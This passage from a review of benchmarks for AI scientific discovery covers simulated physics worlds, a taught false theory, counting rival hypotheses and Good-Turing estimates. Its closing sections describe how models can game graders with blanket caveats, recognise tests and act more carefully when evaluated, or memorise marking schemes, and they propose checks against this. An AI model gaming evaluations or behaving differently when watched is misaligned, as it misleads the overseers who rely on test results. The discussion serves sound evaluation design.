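GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model but passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7. To see why, Wiemann and colleagues varied the number of rounds. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 gave better predictions and explanations than Opus 4.7. After the fourth round, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving significantly, but its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 improved on both measures up to 16 rounds and ended with the better explanations.

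Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. This is plausible, since more data can always improve the constants of a false law, as in the examples of misspecification. It also matches one record from the three-species world well, where GPT-5.5 made four successive fits with the same large error and did not try a different kind of law. However, the curves would look the same if GPT-5.5 had found every law it could by the fourth round. The two models also ran at their makers' default settings, which were high reasoning effort for Opus 4.7 and medium for GPT-5.5.

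Opus 4.7 also sometimes settled on a law early. In one attempt at the oscillator world, it noticed that the particles' velocities swung back and forth, took measurements over longer times, and had the right law by round four. In another attempt with the same prompt, it guessed from the first moments of motion that the force was constant over time. It then tested this guess over shorter and shorter times and submitted it in round five, with 11 rounds left. These shorter measurements were unlikely to expose the error, because the force follows a cosine with a period of four time units and weakens by only 5% in the first 0.2 units, though it reverses completely after two.

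Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when a program chose the starting positions at random. Choosing their own experiments made little difference for the open models, which suggests that they weren't choosing informative ones.

### A taught theory that stops working

Scientists usually begin with a theory that has worked well, but an agent in DiscoverPhysics begins without a theory of its world. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore first teach an agent a false theory and give it good reasons to believe that theory.

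The world is a group of derelict spaceships with 36 objects on board, including printers, feeders, radio beacons and shipments. The agent can move between 15 sites, read instruments and carry out five kinds of maintenance. Each round lasts 24 ticks, after which everything except the agent's notes returns to its starting state. Late in every round, most of the objects fall silent, and the agent has 200 actions to explain why. It must also predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

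According to the taught theory, each visible object is a separate individual and works at its own rate. An introduction includes five predictions from the theory, all exactly right, about objects for which it happens to be true.

For most other objects it is false. Every object has a hidden label, and objects with the same label are really one individual, even if they are on different ships. An individual does one thing per tick, and its objects take turns. If a printer, a beacon and a feeder share a label, they behave like this:

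| Tick | Printer | Beacon | Feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs | silent | idle |
| 2 | idle | answers | idle |
| 3 | idle | silent | moves |
| 4 | runs | silent | idle |

Some maintenance changes an object's label. If the printer gets its own label, it will run on every tick, and the beacon and feeder will alternate. Label changes also cause the stall. Late in each round, scheduled maintenance changes labels until the 36 objects form only nine individuals, so only nine objects can act on each tick and the other 27 have to wait.

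An agent that studies one kind of object at a time can explain each oddity without any of this. Two printers that never run together might share a power supply, two beacons that never answer together might share a radio channel, and a registry that counts fewer individuals than objects might have an odd bookkeeping rule. Each explanation keeps the taught theory and adds to it. The true explanation covers all the oddities, but it requires the agent to think of an individual that isn't any of the objects it can see. This comes closer to needing a new concept than anything in the dark-matter world.

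Li and colleagues made four versions of the world to separate two difficulties. In the *open* versions, the agent has to work out the concepts itself. In the *disclosed* versions, it gets a document that describes hidden labels, shared identity and turn-taking, but leaves out all numbers and which act changes which part of a label. Each kind has one version with the readings spread across the sites and one with some of them collected into tables that put related readings side by side.

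Agents are scored on 18 findings that lead towards the hidden law. A finding counts only if the agent has produced the evidence for it and written the inference in its notes. Their notes are also checked for three larger changes: giving up the taught axiom that each object is one individual, introducing the hidden label, and rewriting the laws in terms of new variables. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges the notes without being told which model wrote them. Three experts marked 51 examples for comparison. The language model's agreement with them was 0.88 on whether the notes made a given claim and 0.75 on whether the notes tied that claim to actual readings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

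### Rejecting a theory without replacing it

Eleven models played all four versions in a simple program that showed them their notes and history and asked for one action at a time. In the open versions, a model gave up the taught axiom in 46.1% of its episodes on average. No model introduced the hidden label or rewrote the variables in any of these episodes. No model predicted all three readings correctly in any version.

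Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5 gave up the axiom in every open episode, while DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it up in 83% of episodes with scattered readings and 92% with collected ones.

Giving up the axiom is close to what we call a flag, but Li and colleagues did not include a version of the world where the taught theory is true throughout. A model that distrusts whatever it is taught would score as well as one that noticed the contradictions. The 46.1% is therefore a hit rate with no false-alarm rate to compare it with, and Opus 5's perfect record is weaker evidence that it noticed the contradictions than it seems.

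The records suggest that models that could see the theory was wrong often lacked the evidence for another, in addition to any difficulty they had imagining one. Each of the three larger changes rests on findings from three different parts of the world. When the readings were scattered and there was no document, agents produced the evidence for an average of 5.0 of the 18 findings and stated the inference for 2.9. Across all four versions, only 11 of 512 episodes contained the complete evidence for any of the three changes. Most agents therefore never had the readings that point to a hidden label, so their failure is weak evidence of whether they could have interpreted those readings.

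Even complete evidence would probably not have been enough. Li and colleagues wrote a script that collects everything needed for the final prediction in 39 actions. A model given the script's full record in a single prompt still failed to predict the three readings. The budget of 200 actions is ample for an agent that already knows where to look, but one that has to find this out needs many more than 39.

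Agents also failed in different ways. In one open episode, GPT-5.6 Sol made ten interventions and corrected a confusion between two causes in its own notes, but then extended its explanation beyond what its tests supported. Gemini 3.6 Flash made no interventions in the same world. It inferred a threshold rule from when the stall occurred and never tested it. Some of Dunbar's genetics students also tested a great deal and still accepted a false mechanism.

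### What disclosure and larger budgets changed

The missing concept seems not to have been the only obstacle, since the document added only about one finding out of 18 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2), averaged over scattered and collected readings. With scattered readings, it raised the number of interventions from 5.0 to 14.8 per episode. With the document, the agents' notes stated an average of 2.22 of the three larger changes, mostly because the document had already stated them. Only 3 of the 261 episodes with the document contained the complete evidence for one of these changes. Collecting the readings in tables added half a finding and left the number of interventions about the same.

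Agents that know the concept run more tests, but usually not where the results would settle the matter. This suggests that generating hypotheses is only part of the problem, since an agent given the right idea may still fail to confirm it.

Li and colleagues also tried three additions to the basic program with five of the models. The first periodically asked the agent to criticise its own account, the second kept a set of rival accounts and favoured tests that could refute them, and the third bred and selected candidate mechanisms. Each added about a fifth or a quarter of a finding, and all three uncertainty intervals included zero. The second addition reduced the number of episodes without any intervention from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the extra tests hardly increased what the agents discovered.

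Two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did better. Each played 16 episodes in its maker's agent program, Claude Code for Fable 5.1 and Codex for Astra. Fable 5.1 made 7.6 findings per episode and Astra made 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same instances. Fable 5.1 rewrote the variables in 5 of its 8 open episodes. Neither system introduced the hidden label in an open episode, and neither got all three predictions right within 200 actions. In its best open episode, Fable 5.1 predicted two readings exactly and missed the third by one, though it had mentioned the true value as a possibility.

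This comparison changes the model and the software together, so it can't show which of them helped. Opus 5 with the basic program averaged 6.7 and 7.1 findings in the two open versions, almost as many as the newer systems. A stronger model may therefore account for much of the improvement.

To see whether the agents had simply run out of actions, Li and colleagues gave the two newer systems 600 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,000 on a single instance, in all four versions. Seven of these 12 longer episodes contained the complete evidence for one of the larger changes, compared with three when the same systems had 200 actions. Fable 5.1 made one exact prediction, when it had both the document and the collected readings. All the open episodes still ended with a wrong prediction. Sol found its last new evidence before the final task by action 168 and then mostly waited, so its extra 1,800 actions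 added almost nothing. This is only one instance, but it suggests that extra actions help only an agent that keeps looking for new evidence.

### Exploring without being asked a question

Both benchmarks give the agent a hint that there is something to explain. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this hint. Its prompt is only "Explore freely and report what you learn."

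The agent works in a simulated room with coloured balls and boxes. It can push, throw, hold and release them, and it can build tools, such as a pendulum that shows whether gravity is tilted. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. In one altered scene, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, red balls attract each other. The agent has up to 100 turns in each scene. A report counts as a discovery only if it correctly states the altered law, including when and to which objects it applies, and the agent's experiments support all the report's claims.

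GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 explorations of the altered scenes (16.7%). The other 11 models made none. Agents could fail because they did not follow up an odd observation. In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten units of time. While holding the blue ball, Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball had the same effect, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

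Yang and colleagues then told Astra that the room might have unusual laws, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so noticing what to investigate was part of the difficulty, but most attempts still failed. When Astra failed, it had often found only part of the law. For example, in one report on the scene with attracting red balls, Astra established that the two tested balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

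Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit. Being able to build tools seems to have helped, since Astra's discovery rate fell to 4.8% without them.

Unlike the other two benchmarks, the ordinary room includes a check for false alarms. Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without enough evidence. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. None of Astra's three reports was rejected. Three reports per model are weak evidence about any one model, but the rejection of about a third of all reports is enough to show that some agents claim new laws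 where there are none.

The discovery rates may overstate Astra's lead over the other models. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 7 of 42 explorations and Astra in 8. The gap between them came from the check on experimental support, which Astra passed 97.6% of the time and Opus 5 never passed. OpenAI made both Astra and the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna, the only other model to pass this check in more than a fifth of its explorations. OpenAI's models may write more careful reports, or the judge may favour their way of writing. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

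### Methods reported to help

Some researchers have tried to improve agents by changing how they record and revise their hypotheses. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, have the agent write each hypothesis as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that states which variables affect which others and how. The agent keeps several of these models at once and repeats the following steps:

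1. Choose an experiment for which the models predict different results.
2. Record each model's prediction before seeing the result.
3. Compare the predictions with the result and describe in words what each model gets wrong.
4. Revise the models, changing constants or equations if that is enough, and otherwise adding or removing a causal link or a hidden variable.
5. Discard any revised model that contradicts earlier results.

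The option of adding a hidden variable gives the agent a regular occasion to ask whether something is missing from all its explanations. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on DiscoverPhysics:

| | Average explanation score | Passed in one attempt | Passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.40 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM | 0.65 | 38.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.52 | 7.3% | 27.3% |
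| GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM | 0.75 | 56.4% | 63.6% |

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, and the results help explain these large gains. GPT-5.5's explanation score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 when it wrote its hypotheses as ordinary text instead of equations, to 0.47 when the experiments were random, and to 0.63 when it kept only one hypothesis. The score fell only to 0.71 when the agent rewrote its models freely instead of using the fixed kinds of revision. Choosing experiments by how the models disagreed thus worked well here, despite the risk that all the models leave out the same thing. The agent also revised its models after each experiment and could add a hidden variable to them, which may reduce that risk.

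The size of the improvement depends on a low baseline. Wiemann and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 alone passed 21.7% of worlds in one attempt, three times the figure in the table. The two studies may not have used the same worlds. Zhao and colleagues say they used all 22, but every five-attempt pass rate they report for the benchmark is a whole number of elevenths, which would be unlikely with 22 worlds. They may have run only the 11 public ones. They also seem to have allowed longer searches. In their main example, the agent was still revising its law in round 59, while the original test ended after 16 rounds.

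If there were 11 worlds, GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM solved seven and left four unsolved. Wiemann and colleagues had found four public worlds in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed every time, including those with dark matter and three species. The overall pass rates don't show whether the four worlds that GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM left unsolved are the same ones. Zhao and colleagues follow the Yukawa world in detail, where the agent had to change the form of an equation but did not have to think of anything invisible.

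In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from earlier attempts. After each batch, a language model compares the successful and unsuccessful attempts and writes short lessons, including common mistakes and how to recover from them. The agent reads the most useful lessons before its next attempts.

Chandra and colleagues tested this mainly on Interphyre, a set of physical puzzles they created. On its two hardest levels, models without the lessons almost never succeeded. With the lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% of the puzzles on one level and 96% on the other, and GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76%. On tasks from other collections, including DiscoverPhysics, they report that their method did best in 9 of 10 combinations of task and model.

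The puzzle results are weak evidence about whether agents notice missing hypotheses. The physics in Interphyre is ordinary, and the puzzles are hard because they require applying it precisely. A typical lesson for a catapult puzzle is to start with a low drop height and adjust it by halving the range. Some recorded mistakes, such as assuming that a result will change smoothly when a setting does, could also be useful in unfamiliar worlds. But the agent learns these lessons by practising on many similar puzzles and finding out whether it has solved them. A scientist with one unexplained phenomenon usually has no similar cases to practise on and nobody to confirm the answer.

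### Marking, human comparison and invented worlds

All three benchmarks use a language model to grade explanations, and this judge can make mistakes when an agent describes the truth in unexpected terms. Wiemann and colleagues print an example from a world whose force follows a *fractional Laplacian*, a modified version of the operator that gives ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 described a plain inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions for new particles were almost perfect. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional operator. But in two dimensions, the fractional Laplacian of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, so Qwen3.5 may have found the right law.

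Marking by prediction avoids this problem but has the opposite weakness. GPT-5.5's results suggest that a false law with well-chosen constants can predict well. Li and colleagues' final task is a good compromise, because the agent must predict exact numbers after an intervention it has not seen. An agent could still, in principle, reach the right numbers with a different theory. Fable 5.1 did not reach its one exact prediction by the route the designers had planned, though in its notes it derived the readings from turn-taking and changes of label.

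None of the three studies reports how well people do, so it is hard to say whether passing half the worlds of DiscoverPhysics is poor or excellent. Li and colleagues suggest testing human volunteers to find out how difficult their world is. The closest human result is Dunbar's, in which 5 of 20 students found a genetic mechanism other than the one he had taught them. His task was much smaller than a world of 36 objects, and his students knew far less than a current model, so this shows only that people also hold on to a mechanism they have just learned. It would be unfair to expect agents to replace a taught theory within a few hundred actions if trained scientists could not.

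People also designed these worlds, which affects what the agents' successes and failures show. Many of the laws in DiscoverPhysics come from the history of physics, including the ether, dark matter and the expansion of space. An agent can find such a law by recognising it, so a success is weak evidence that the agent could think of something new. A failure is more informative, because the agent missed an idea it already knew. UltraDiscovery contains less that an agent could recognise, but it is a single world, and the agents' difficulties may partly come from its particular rules and vocabulary. Its designers also made sure that the available instruments could reveal the hidden law. Research in the natural world has no such guarantee, and an agent that has learned from designed worlds to expect a complete explanation could claim to have found one too soon.

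## How much of the space of rivals models list for themselves

When an AI system writes the list of rival hypotheses itself, usually nobody knows what it left out, unlike in tests where the tester removes a hypothesis from the list. An agent in the simulated worlds could succeed with one good guess, but a careful scientist also wants to know which other explanations fit the same data, because the next experiment has to distinguish between them.

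### Puzzles with a known number of answers

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, uses puzzles small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the data. In one kind, a model is given a top view of a grid, showing which squares hold blocks, and proposes the height of each stack. If three squares hold blocks and a stack can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid answers. In another, the model is given a record of which parts of a network respond when one part is disturbed, and proposes a diagram of which parts affect which. In a third, it proposes a logical formula linking the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring.

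The model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, and the prompt includes its earlier ones. Chen and colleagues then calculate three measures:

- *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the data.
- *Uniqueness*, or novelty, is the share of proposals that differ from all earlier ones, whether or not they fit.
- *Recovery* is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of valid hypotheses that exist.

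Suppose there are 20 valid hypotheses and a model makes 10 proposals. Nine fit the data, but they include only four different hypotheses. Validity is 90%, and uniqueness is 50% because the invalid proposal also counts as a different one. Recovery is 4/20, or 20%, out of a possible 50% for ten proposals. The model would look excellent on a test that required only one valid explanation, although it missed 16 of the 20.

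The best models recovered nearly everything in the original block and network puzzles, so Chen and colleagues gave three of them larger ones:

| Recovery | Blocks, 27 valid answers | Blocks, 125 valid answers | Network of six parts | Network, 160 valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 64.8% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 99.8% | 57.7% |

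Every proposal in the two larger puzzles was valid, so the models missed valid diagrams only because they repeated earlier proposals. Drawing 160 times at random, with replacement, from the 160 valid diagrams would find about 63% of them, and Grok-4 found fewer than that.

The logical formulas were harder. GPT-5's recovery fell from 100% at the easiest level to 48% at the hardest, partly because its validity also fell, to 65%. The models' proposals were strongly skewed toward simple formulas. In one comparison, the reported percentages are consistent with 78 valid formulas, 29 of them complex, and none of the seven models proposed a complex one. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each exact complexity in turn, Grok-4 found about 5 of the 29 and GPT-5 found one, but GPT-5's total fell because it had fewer attempts left for simple formulas. Tripling the number of proposals did not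 reliably help either.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep recovering rivals for longer. But a model's answers can all be correct and still leave out a large part of the set of rivals.

Most scientific questions have no complete list of answers, so *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different predictions a set of hypotheses makes about new cases. Suppose a rule turns 1, 10 and 100 into 1. It might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always give 1. For 12, the first hypothesis predicts 21 and the other two predict 1, so the three make two different predictions. The last two differ only at zero, so listing both adds little. The measure is useful for planning experiments, but it only compares the listed hypotheses and can't count the ones left off.

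He and his colleagues also found that benchmarks with one official answer marked about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong. Training a model on such benchmarks could teach it to guess the expected answer without looking for others.

### Hypotheses from real records

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark built from 988 real cases, including biomedical papers, company filings and accident reports. GPT-5.4 prepared the cases by removing the conclusions from accident reports and similar records while keeping the facts, and by assembling the background for scientific papers from earlier literature. The model being tested then proposes one hypothesis for a scientific case, or any number for other cases, and gives evidence or a test plan for each.

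There is no answer key, so another language model compares the proposals of two systems and judges which are better, using criteria such as how well they fit the facts and how many distinct directions they cover. Human experts also judged 1,500 comparisons and produced almost the same overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, though the correlation was only 0.53 in biomedical science.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the top three of 15 models. Hypotheses taken from the original documents were included anonymously and came fourth. None of the criteria is whether a hypothesis is true, so if a report blames a crash on a loose bolt, a model could outrank it with five plausible causes that don't include the bolt. The ranking is good evidence of which lists seem most useful to a reader, but little evidence of how complete they are.

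Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including one for comparing competing hypotheses. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Opus 4.6. Zhong and colleagues suggest that working through several steps can shrink the set of candidates. Anyone using a procedure to make a model consider more rivals should therefore count the rivals in the model's final answer to check that it works.

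### Planted hypotheses and the ones an agent missed

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants 351 effects in 15 simulated data sets, so the full list of correct answers is known. For example, customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago might be six percentage points more likely to leave. An agent gets a table with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows, and is told only which outcome to explain. As in listing rivals, the agent has to make its list complete, though the planted effects are all true together and so are not rivals.

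The study's own agent, HypAgent, found 51% of the planted effects, compared with 39% for Claude Code. After each discovery, HypAgent subtracts what the discovery explains from the outcome and searches what remains. Without this step, it found 12 percentage points fewer of the effects and produced 69% more duplicates. Subtraction seems a sensible remedy for the repetition in HypoSpace, at least where effects are additive and an agent can subtract them.

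HypAgent missed 172 effects, for these reasons:

| Reason | Missed effects | Share of all 351 |
|---|---|---|
| It had the variable but the wrong form of effect | 87 | 25% |
| It never found the variable | 53 | 15% |
| It got the size of the effect wrong | 32 | 9% |

An effect has the wrong form if, for example, the agent reports a steady rise when the risk jumps at 47 days. The size had to be within 10% of the true value, which is strict. If we count those 32 errors as correct, the agent found 60% of the effects. It described relevant variables wrongly more often than it overlooked them.

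The 15% may understate how much an agent would overlook in real data. Claude Opus 4.8 suggested the effects to plant, and HypAgent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family, so an effect that no Claude model would think of had little chance of entering the test. The designers also limited the effects to seven kinds chosen in advance.

### Estimating what repeated sampling has not yet found

Without an answer key, a tester can ask a model the same question many times and see how often something new appears. The *Good-Turing* rule estimates how much is still to come. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The rule is

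chance that the next answer is new ≈ (number of hypotheses seen exactly once) / (number of answers).

If we sample 100 answers from a model and 12 hypotheses appear only once, there is about a 12% chance that the next sample will be a hypothesis it has not yet produced. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls this probability the *missing mass*. It could belong to one hypothesis or be spread over a thousand, so it doesn't measure the share of hypotheses still unlisted.

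To see why the rule works, hide one of the 100 answers and ask whether it would be new to someone who had seen the other 99. It would be new only if its hypothesis appeared once, which is true of 12 answers in 100. More exactly, suppose the model proposes a certain hypothesis with probability *p*. The chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* answers is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* gives its average contribution to the estimate:

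*p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

Its average contribution to the true missing mass is *p* times the chance that it has not appeared:

*p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*. Added up over all hypotheses, the averages differ by at most 1/*n*.

A single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds for any set of probabilities. At 95% confidence, the bound is 52 percentage points with 100 answers, which is too loose to be useful, and about 5 points with 10,000. The actual error is usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but an estimate from 100 answers is still rough.

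The rule assumes that the answers are independent, so the model must not see its earlier answers, though in HypoSpace it does. The tester must also count different wordings of one hypothesis as the same answer, or "too little water" and "drought" will each look like a rare idea. The tester can also count only hypotheses that fit the evidence. If 5 of the 12 do, the estimated probability of a new valid hypothesis is 5%.

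If the model would never propose the true hypothesis, *p* is zero, and so are both contributions above. The estimate is therefore the same whether or not such a hypothesis exists. For example, if someone had asked Darwin a hundred times for a theory of heredity, he might have answered pangenesis every time. No theory would have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of what was missing would have been zero.

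Very rare hypotheses cause nearly the same problem. A model that proposes something once in a million answers needs about 700,000 answers for an even chance of producing it. Changing the question can work better than repeating it. Grok-4, for example, produced complex formulas only when asked for them. A tester could also ask a different model or a person. If either proposes a valid hypothesis that never appeared in the first model's answers, the tester has found a gap that the estimate could not show. But models and people that learned from the same textbooks may miss the same hypotheses.

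### AI as a remedy for overlooked alternatives

Stanford's argument is about human scientists, and a machine might overlook different things. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky propose using this difference to search for unconceived alternatives with a pair of neural networks. The generator produces artificial data that resemble the available observations, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the artificial data from the real. Each improves by competing with the other. If the generator learns the pattern behind the observations, it can produce possible phenomena that scientists have not considered, and scientists can then build theories that allow for them.

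Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that generators tend to repeat a few kinds of output (much as the models in HypoSpace do) and that nobody can test complex software thoroughly enough to be sure it is reliable. Human scientists would also have to judge which invented phenomena to take seriously.

A larger difficulty is that the generator produces data, not the theories that are missing. A generator trained on optical measurements from before 1850 might have predicted that light is slower in water, but someone would still have had to think of Maxwell's idea that light is an electromagnetic disturbance. The proposal seems most promising where an odd but possible observation would suggest the missing theory, and less so where two theories predict the same observations.

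In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) search among ideas directly. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of measuring performance. One program learned which ideas fit together in a paper. Another learned which combinations researchers were likely to propose, given their earlier work. The system looks for combinations that fit together well but that researchers are unlikely to propose.

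The system's 300 proposals were equivalent to about 225 entirely different ones, by a measure that discounts overlap. Claude Opus 4.7's 300 proposals, each made in a separate conversation, were equivalent to only 56.5. Writing all 300 in one conversation raised Claude's figure to 198, so starting a new conversation for each proposal caused much of the repetition. Ten raters gave the system's ideas and Claude's the same average score for quality, though they rated only ten ideas from each.

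Artiles and colleagues also built a version from papers published before 2025 and had it rank 1.14 million combinations of three ideas. With no preference for unlikely combinations, its top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, compared with 21 expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning the three ideas had never appeared together before. A moderate preference for combinations that researchers were unlikely to propose raised the number of new ones to 40, compared with 12 expected by chance. Those 40 were still only 3% of the new combinations that appeared in 2025 papers.

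Researchers reached the combinations in 2025 papers without the system, so this test can show that the system recognises promising new combinations, but not that it finds ones people would have missed. Artiles and colleagues say that stronger evidence would take years to collect. Two of them co-founded the company that funded the work and sells tools for research discovery.

The system can only recombine ideas already in the literature, so it might have connected projectiles to Fermat's principle but could not have introduced a new concept. The agents in UltraDiscovery also failed to introduce a new concept when nobody told them about the hidden label.

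A system that goes further beyond what it has learned will also make more mistakes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a model's new true statements come with false ones in a fixed proportion. If plausible new candidates have a 20% chance of being true, the model will produce four false ones for each true one. That ratio is acceptable when candidates are easy to test, but when each test takes a year, a longer list of rivals may be of little use without a good way to choose among them.

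### AI as a cause of narrower research

If many scientists ask the same few models for hypotheses, they may all get the same short list. Artiles and colleagues found a small example of this when they put ten of Claude's ideas through an automated research program that refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of the original ideas centred on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the final reports did. None of the ten reports based on ideas from the researchers' own system did. Ten ideas are too few for a precise comparison, but the change suggests that a system can lose unusual hypotheses even after listing them.

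Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers to see whether research narrows when scientists use AI. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six disciplines. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

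The sample is enormous, but these comparisons are between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and scientists in data-rich areas may have more reason to use it. Much of the period also came before today's language models. And a field could study fewer topics while considering more explanations for each.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, seems to have had the opposite effect in one area. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one, but found no such shift in early drug development. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation for narrowing. If scientists go where the data are, a tool that supplies data about neglected subjects should spread them out.

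Neither study counted rival hypotheses. An experiment could do so by giving 20 research groups the same unexplained data and letting half of them use a language model. Suppose each group with a model listed eight valid hypotheses and each group without one listed five, but the ten groups with a model had only 12 different hypotheses between them, while the other ten had 30. Using the model would have lengthened each group's list but left the field with 18 fewer alternatives.

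## Whether a good score shows real detection

A model that flags most incomplete lists may have compared the hypotheses with the evidence, or it may have flagged lists out of habit, recognised the test, or remembered the answers. A tester has to rule out these shortcuts before crediting the model with detection. This is also reasoning by elimination, so the tester's list of shortcuts may be incomplete.

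### Routine caveats

Suppose a system adds "other explanations are possible" to every answer. When the right answer to the half-life question is missing from the list, the system says 4 hours fits best, and a lenient grader counts the caveat as a flag. When the right answer is on the list, the system says 6 hours fits best, and the grader ignores the caveat and marks the answer correct. The system gets full marks on both halves of a matched pair.

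To prevent this, the tester can require every flag to include an observation that conflicts with each listed hypothesis. For the half-life question, the system would have to write that half-lives of 2, 3 and 4 hours predict about 125, 250 and 354 counts, while the counter recorded 489. A program can check these numbers. If the list were complete, it would include 6 hours, and the system could not give a true conflict for that half-life because it predicts 500 counts, close to the number recorded.

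Li and colleagues used a similar rule in UltraDiscovery. A program searched the event log for the evidence behind each finding, and the judge had to quote the agent's notes word for word.

### Recognising the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. A question with four lettered options looks more like an exam than a request from a colleague. A model that recognises an exam might treat the question as a possible trick and check for a missing answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

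It would also help the model to know how often answers are missing. Take a system with a d′ of 1 that wants to be right as often as possible:

| Share of incomplete lists it expects | Incomplete lists flagged | Complete lists flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The system distinguishes complete from incomplete lists equally well in both rows. But when it starts with a low probability that a list is incomplete, it flags the list only if the misfit is much larger. A hit rate of 69% in a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete lists could therefore fall to almost zero in ordinary use. Testers should vary the proportion of incomplete lists between batches, include some batches with only complete lists, and keep the proportions secret.

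Keeping the proportion of incomplete lists secret doesn't help if a model can recognize those lists by how they look. Li and colleagues checked for similar clues by showing a model only what an agent knows before its first observation. The model predicted none of the final outcomes exactly. A tester can similarly show a model the lists of hypotheses without the data. If the model still flags incomplete lists more often than complete ones, something in the wording reveals which lists are incomplete.

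It is hard to say how much evaluation awareness contributes to current scores. Cues clearly affect scores. GPT-6 Astra discovered more altered laws when researchers told it to look for them and gave it a clue, and Claude Opus 5 rejected more impossible beams when asked only whether they were feasible. But the researchers supplied these cues, so the results don't show what a model does when it infers on its own that it is being tested.

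A tester could tell the model in half the runs that it is taking a test. If its hit rate is higher in those runs, it is less careful when it isn't told. If the hit rate is the same, the model may have recognised the test without being told. A better check is to hide the same problem in ordinary work, for example in a request to analyse data that mentions three possible causes in passing.

### Remembering the answer or the marking scheme

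A model can notice that Maxwell's theory is missing from a list because it remembers the theory. Relying on memory is harder when the questions use invented worlds or new numbers. For example, if every copy of the half-life question has a different half-life, no textbook contains the answer.

A model may also have seen the marking scheme in training. Wiemann and colleagues published the marking schemes for the public worlds of DiscoverPhysics but not for the private ones, and removed the private worlds' names from their results. However, other researchers can request access to the full set, and a language model marks the explanations using the private schemes. Secrecy therefore also depends on how these researchers and that model's provider handle the material.

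If a later model does much better on the public worlds than on the private ones, it may have learned the public worlds' marking schemes. But with only 11 worlds in each half, even a large gap is weak evidence of this. Suppose a model passes eight public worlds and four private ones. If 12 passes fell at random among the 22 worlds, eight or more would be in the public half about one time in ten.

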